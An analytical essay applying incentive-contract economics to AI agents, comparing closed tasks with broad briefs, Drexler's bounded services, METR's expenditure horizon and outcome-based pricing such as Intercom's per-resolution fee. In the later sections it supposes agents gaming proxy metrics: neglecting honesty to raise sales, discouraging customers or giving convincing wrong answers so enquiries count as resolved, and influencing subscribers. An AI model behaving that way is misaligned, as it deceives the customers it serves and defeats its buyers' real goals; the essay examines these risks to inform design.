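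Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is that when a job has several parts that compete for attention, paying for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. This doesn't depend on luck affecting the outcome. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to concentrate on the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Or suppose a shop assistant has ten hours to divide between selling and looking after past customers, and the shop's gain is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, but a commission on sales alone could lead the assistant to spend all ten hours selling, which gives 10 × 0 = 0. A fixed wage can therefore be best even when the employer can measure sales accurately.

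Employers can also limit what a worker is allowed to do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as a substitute for paying for performance. They expect the strictest limits where performance is hardest to measure, and cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives when some of the work is hard to assess. In their model, it is also better to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Applied to AI, this would mean giving closed tasks to agents with strong incentives to finish them, and leaving the rest to people or to agents under tighter restrictions.

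A language model earns no wage, so r has to describe the risk aversion of the company that sells the agent, which bears the financial risk. If that company has 10,000 similar contracts, good and bad luck can average out, which brings r close to zero and α close to one. A recession that hit every customer at once wouldn't average out. Noise should therefore matter less to a large AI company than to a single salesperson. An agent that aims at sales still has a reason to neglect refunds, honesty and anything else the sales figure leaves out.

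In practice, firms often pay for results in the uncertain settings where doing so is a poor choice under the simple model. To explain this, Prendergast (2000) argues in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* that a firm can assign tasks and monitor the work when it knows what its workers should be doing. Otherwise it has to let them decide, and it pays by results to keep their decisions in line with its interests. The published version, *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a company that knows little about the business it is entering. The company leaves most decisions to a project manager and pays him according to output, because it has no other good way to monitor him.

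*An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* later tested Prendergast's theory. It reports that workers had more authority in riskier settings. After controlling for authority, it also found clearer evidence that risk discourages incentive pay, as the theory predicts.

This is probably the best economic argument for the fifth premise. The owner can order a checkout page because she knows what it should do, but she may have no idea what would make her shop popular in Brazil. To divide that project into closed tasks, she would need the knowledge she hopes to buy. If agents become much better than their customers at identifying which steps are worth taking, more buyers will be in the position of Prendergast's company. However, paying by results controls a project manager because he wants the money, whereas it changes an agent's behaviour only if the seller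 uses the results to instruct, train or replace the agent.

### Twenty pieces or one brief

A buyer who could divide the work still has to decide whether doing so is worth the trouble. Suppose a project would need 20 closed tasks, each costing $150 to specify and check. The alternative is a single brief that takes $300 to write and supervise but has a 5% chance of leading to a $40,000 loss. If we leave out the agents' running costs, the comparison is

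closed tasks: 20 × $150 = $3,000

one brief: $300 + 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,300

The brief is cheaper by $700. The two cost the same when the chance of a loss is

p = ($3,000 − $300) / $40,000 = 6.75%

so at a 7% risk the buyer should divide the work. The numbers are invented, but a 5% chance of disaster can be acceptable to a careful buyer if checking is expensive enough.

Better agents lower the cost of both arrangements. They should cause fewer losses under a broad brief, but they can also complete longer closed tasks, so the buyer has fewer pieces to specify and check. If each doubling of the time horizon halves both the number of pieces and the risk, the comparison changes like this:

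| | Now | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of closed tasks | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of closed tasks | $3,000 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Risk under one brief | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Cost of one brief | $2,300 | $1,300 | $800 |
| Break-even risk | 6.75% | 3% | 1.125% |

After two doublings, the closed tasks are slightly cheaper than the brief, so progress on long closed tasks can reduce demand for broad briefs. This assumes that a task twice as long costs no more to check. If checking costs rose in proportion to length, the closed tasks would still cost $3,000, well above the brief's $2,300. Help with checking would favor the closed tasks. If an agent wrote good tests that cut the cost of each of the 20 original pieces from $150 to $100, they would cost $2,000 in total, less than the brief.

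A single buyer will rarely know the risk precisely enough for this calculation. Distinguishing a 5% risk from a 6.75% risk would take around 1,200 comparable briefs, which a large seller or an insurer could collect but most shops could not. A cautious buyer might also refuse the brief at a 5% risk because a $40,000 loss would close her business, even though the average cost is lower.

The break-even risk also depends on who pays for the loss. If half of it falls on outsiders, such as customers who never get their money back, the buyer counts only the other $20,000, and her break-even risk doubles to 13.5%. Unclear liability could therefore encourage broad briefs as well as discourage them. A guarantee from the seller protects the buyer, but the seller will presumably add the expected loss to the price.

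Agents can also waste money without causing a disaster. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) compares how models spend money on payments and on research. With spending split equally between the two, the models wasted an estimated $21 to $71 of every $100. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest estimate, wasting 2.7% of what it spent on payments and 39.2% of what it spent on research. Almost all of the wasted research money went to running the model.

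At 21%, the lowest of these rates, waste would add $63 to a $300 brief. If the agent also controlled a $10,000 advertising budget, waste at the same rate would cost another $2,100 and bring the total for the brief to $4,400, well above the $3,000 for closed tasks. Rates from one benchmark may not apply to advertising, but buyers would have good reason to approve large purchases themselves and leave small ones to the agent.

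### People who keep the outcome

Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very capable AI without giving any one agent a far-reaching goal. He describes many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might propose plans, another criticise them and a third carry out an approved step. People set the overall goal and choose among the options.

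The shop's owner would still care about next month's sales, but no service would need to be aimed at them. The page-building service would succeed when the page passed its tests, and the pricing service would succeed when it delivered a sound analysis of rivals' prices. In the example above, this arrangement costs $3,000. The proposal doesn't require weak agents or short tasks, so it is compatible with a future in which a single closed task might replace a year of human work.

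OpenAI's research already works somewhat like this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to deploy new systems. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Between January and August, agents contributed more to writing code and running experiments, but researchers rarely gave them high-level planning.

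Researchers use a great deal of agent labour even though they still do the planning themselves. According to TechRadar, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

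These figures show that delegating work to agents under human direction can use up a very large budget. They are weaker evidence about buyers in general, because the dollar amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for its own product, and few companies have staff as skilled at using agents or as much spare computing power.

They also suggest that human checking could strain Drexler's arrangement. If a working day is eight hours, 5.7 days of agent labour come to about 46 hours. At ten minutes of human checking per agent hour, checking would take 7.6 hours, almost the researcher's whole day. To use more agents, the researcher would have to spend less time checking each hour of their work. Agents can do some of the checking by reviewing one another's work, as they did in the Bun port, and a person can still choose the direction without reading every line.

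But the buyer could also save time by letting an agent decide which task to order next. Suppose the owner has an agent read the sales figures each morning and order whatever work it thinks will improve them. Each service it uses could have a closed task, but the agent ordering the work would still have the goal of improving sales. Drexler's arrangement lasts only while people decide which tasks to order, so buyers must either think their own choices are worth the time or accept the extra cost to keep control.

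### When a person becomes the better buy

A buyer with a fixed budget might want to pay an agent for part of a job and a person for the rest. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent, each working alone, would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent gives better value below that budget and the person above it. The measure assumes the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's, so an agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

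METR estimated how much human labour it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

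Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1%, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of these two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, though these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. He rejected some of the others for being fitted too closely to the exact finishing line.

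A buyer can save money by stopping an agent before its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $500 and another 0.32% with the next $2,800. Its expenditure horizon is $3,300, because a person would charge the same amount for the same 1.32%. But the agent's last 0.32% costs $8,750 per 1%, over three times the person's price. The buyer should stop the agent after $500, having saved $2,000 on the person's price for the first 1%, and hire the person for any further improvement.

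METR's estimates also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 5. The results in *TasteVal* suggest that the omission matters, since Opus 5.5 beat the experts at a small fraction of their cost. METR also measured agents working alone, while most buyers can combine them with people.

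The speedrun is a closed task, and METR chose it partly because its results are easy to verify. The expenditure horizon is therefore little evidence about work judged by its outcome, but the idea behind it could apply there. An agent might improve a shop's sales cheaply by fixing obvious faults in the website, then spend much more on advertising ideas that don't work. The owner could then do best by hiring the agent for a small closed job and having a person take over before the agent's spending stopped producing gains.

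### What "outcome" means in a contract

Some companies already sell agents with what they call outcome-based pricing. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of 99 cents for each enquiry its agent, Fin, resolves. An enquiry counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. The charge depends on what the customer does, so the work isn't fully closed. But it is settled soon after the conversation, whether or not the customer is still loyal a year later.

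"Outcome" can refer to events with very different footprints:

| What the buyer pays for | When the result is known | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that passes fixed tests | Minutes | The test files and the machine |
| A resolved enquiry | Hours or days | One customer's patience and understanding |
| An increase in quarterly sales | Three months | Shoppers, rivals, couriers and the economy |
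| Customers who stay for a year | A year | All of these, and the quality of the product |

A contract can cause harm even when the result is judged soon after the work. If a customer's silence counts as success, an agent that aims to resolve enquiries benefits when customers give up. It could make a human adviser hard to reach, or give an answer that sounds convincing until the customer tries it. Counting an enquiry as resolved only if the customer doesn't return with it within 30 days would discourage false answers, but it would also widen the causal footprint, because more could happen to the customer before the result is judged.

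How a seller charges for an agent is also separate from what the agent tries to achieve. Intercom could charge for each resolved enquiry but tell Fin to answer accurately and pass difficult cases to a person. It could train Fin on conversations that reviewers had graded for accuracy, without ever using the invoices as a reward. Intercom's income would then depend on customers' reactions, but Fin's training would not. Conversely, a company that charges a flat monthly fee could train its agent to keep people subscribed, which would give the agent a reason to influence them for months.

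Growth in outcome-based pricing is therefore only weak evidence that agents will pursue outcomes, although it does push them in that direction. A company that earns 99 cents per resolution makes the most money from the version of its agent that resolves the most enquiries. If it tests eight versions each month and keeps the most profitable, it selects for resolving enquiries, even though the income is never used in training. Choosing one version from eight provides at most three bits of information, far less than millions of scored attempts, but the choices made each month would all favour the same result.

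Sellers can most easily use an outcome directly as a reward when it arrives quickly, happens often and is recorded automatically, as with clicks, donations, resolved enquiries and purchases within an hour. A service that handles 10,000 conversations a day can collect 300,000 results in a month, enough to detect small differences between versions of an agent. If buyers do reward agents for outcomes, they will probably start with this kind of work, where success depends on the reactions of many people over a short time. An election gives a campaign agent only one result every few years, so a developer would have to train it on something quicker than votes, such as polls or donations.
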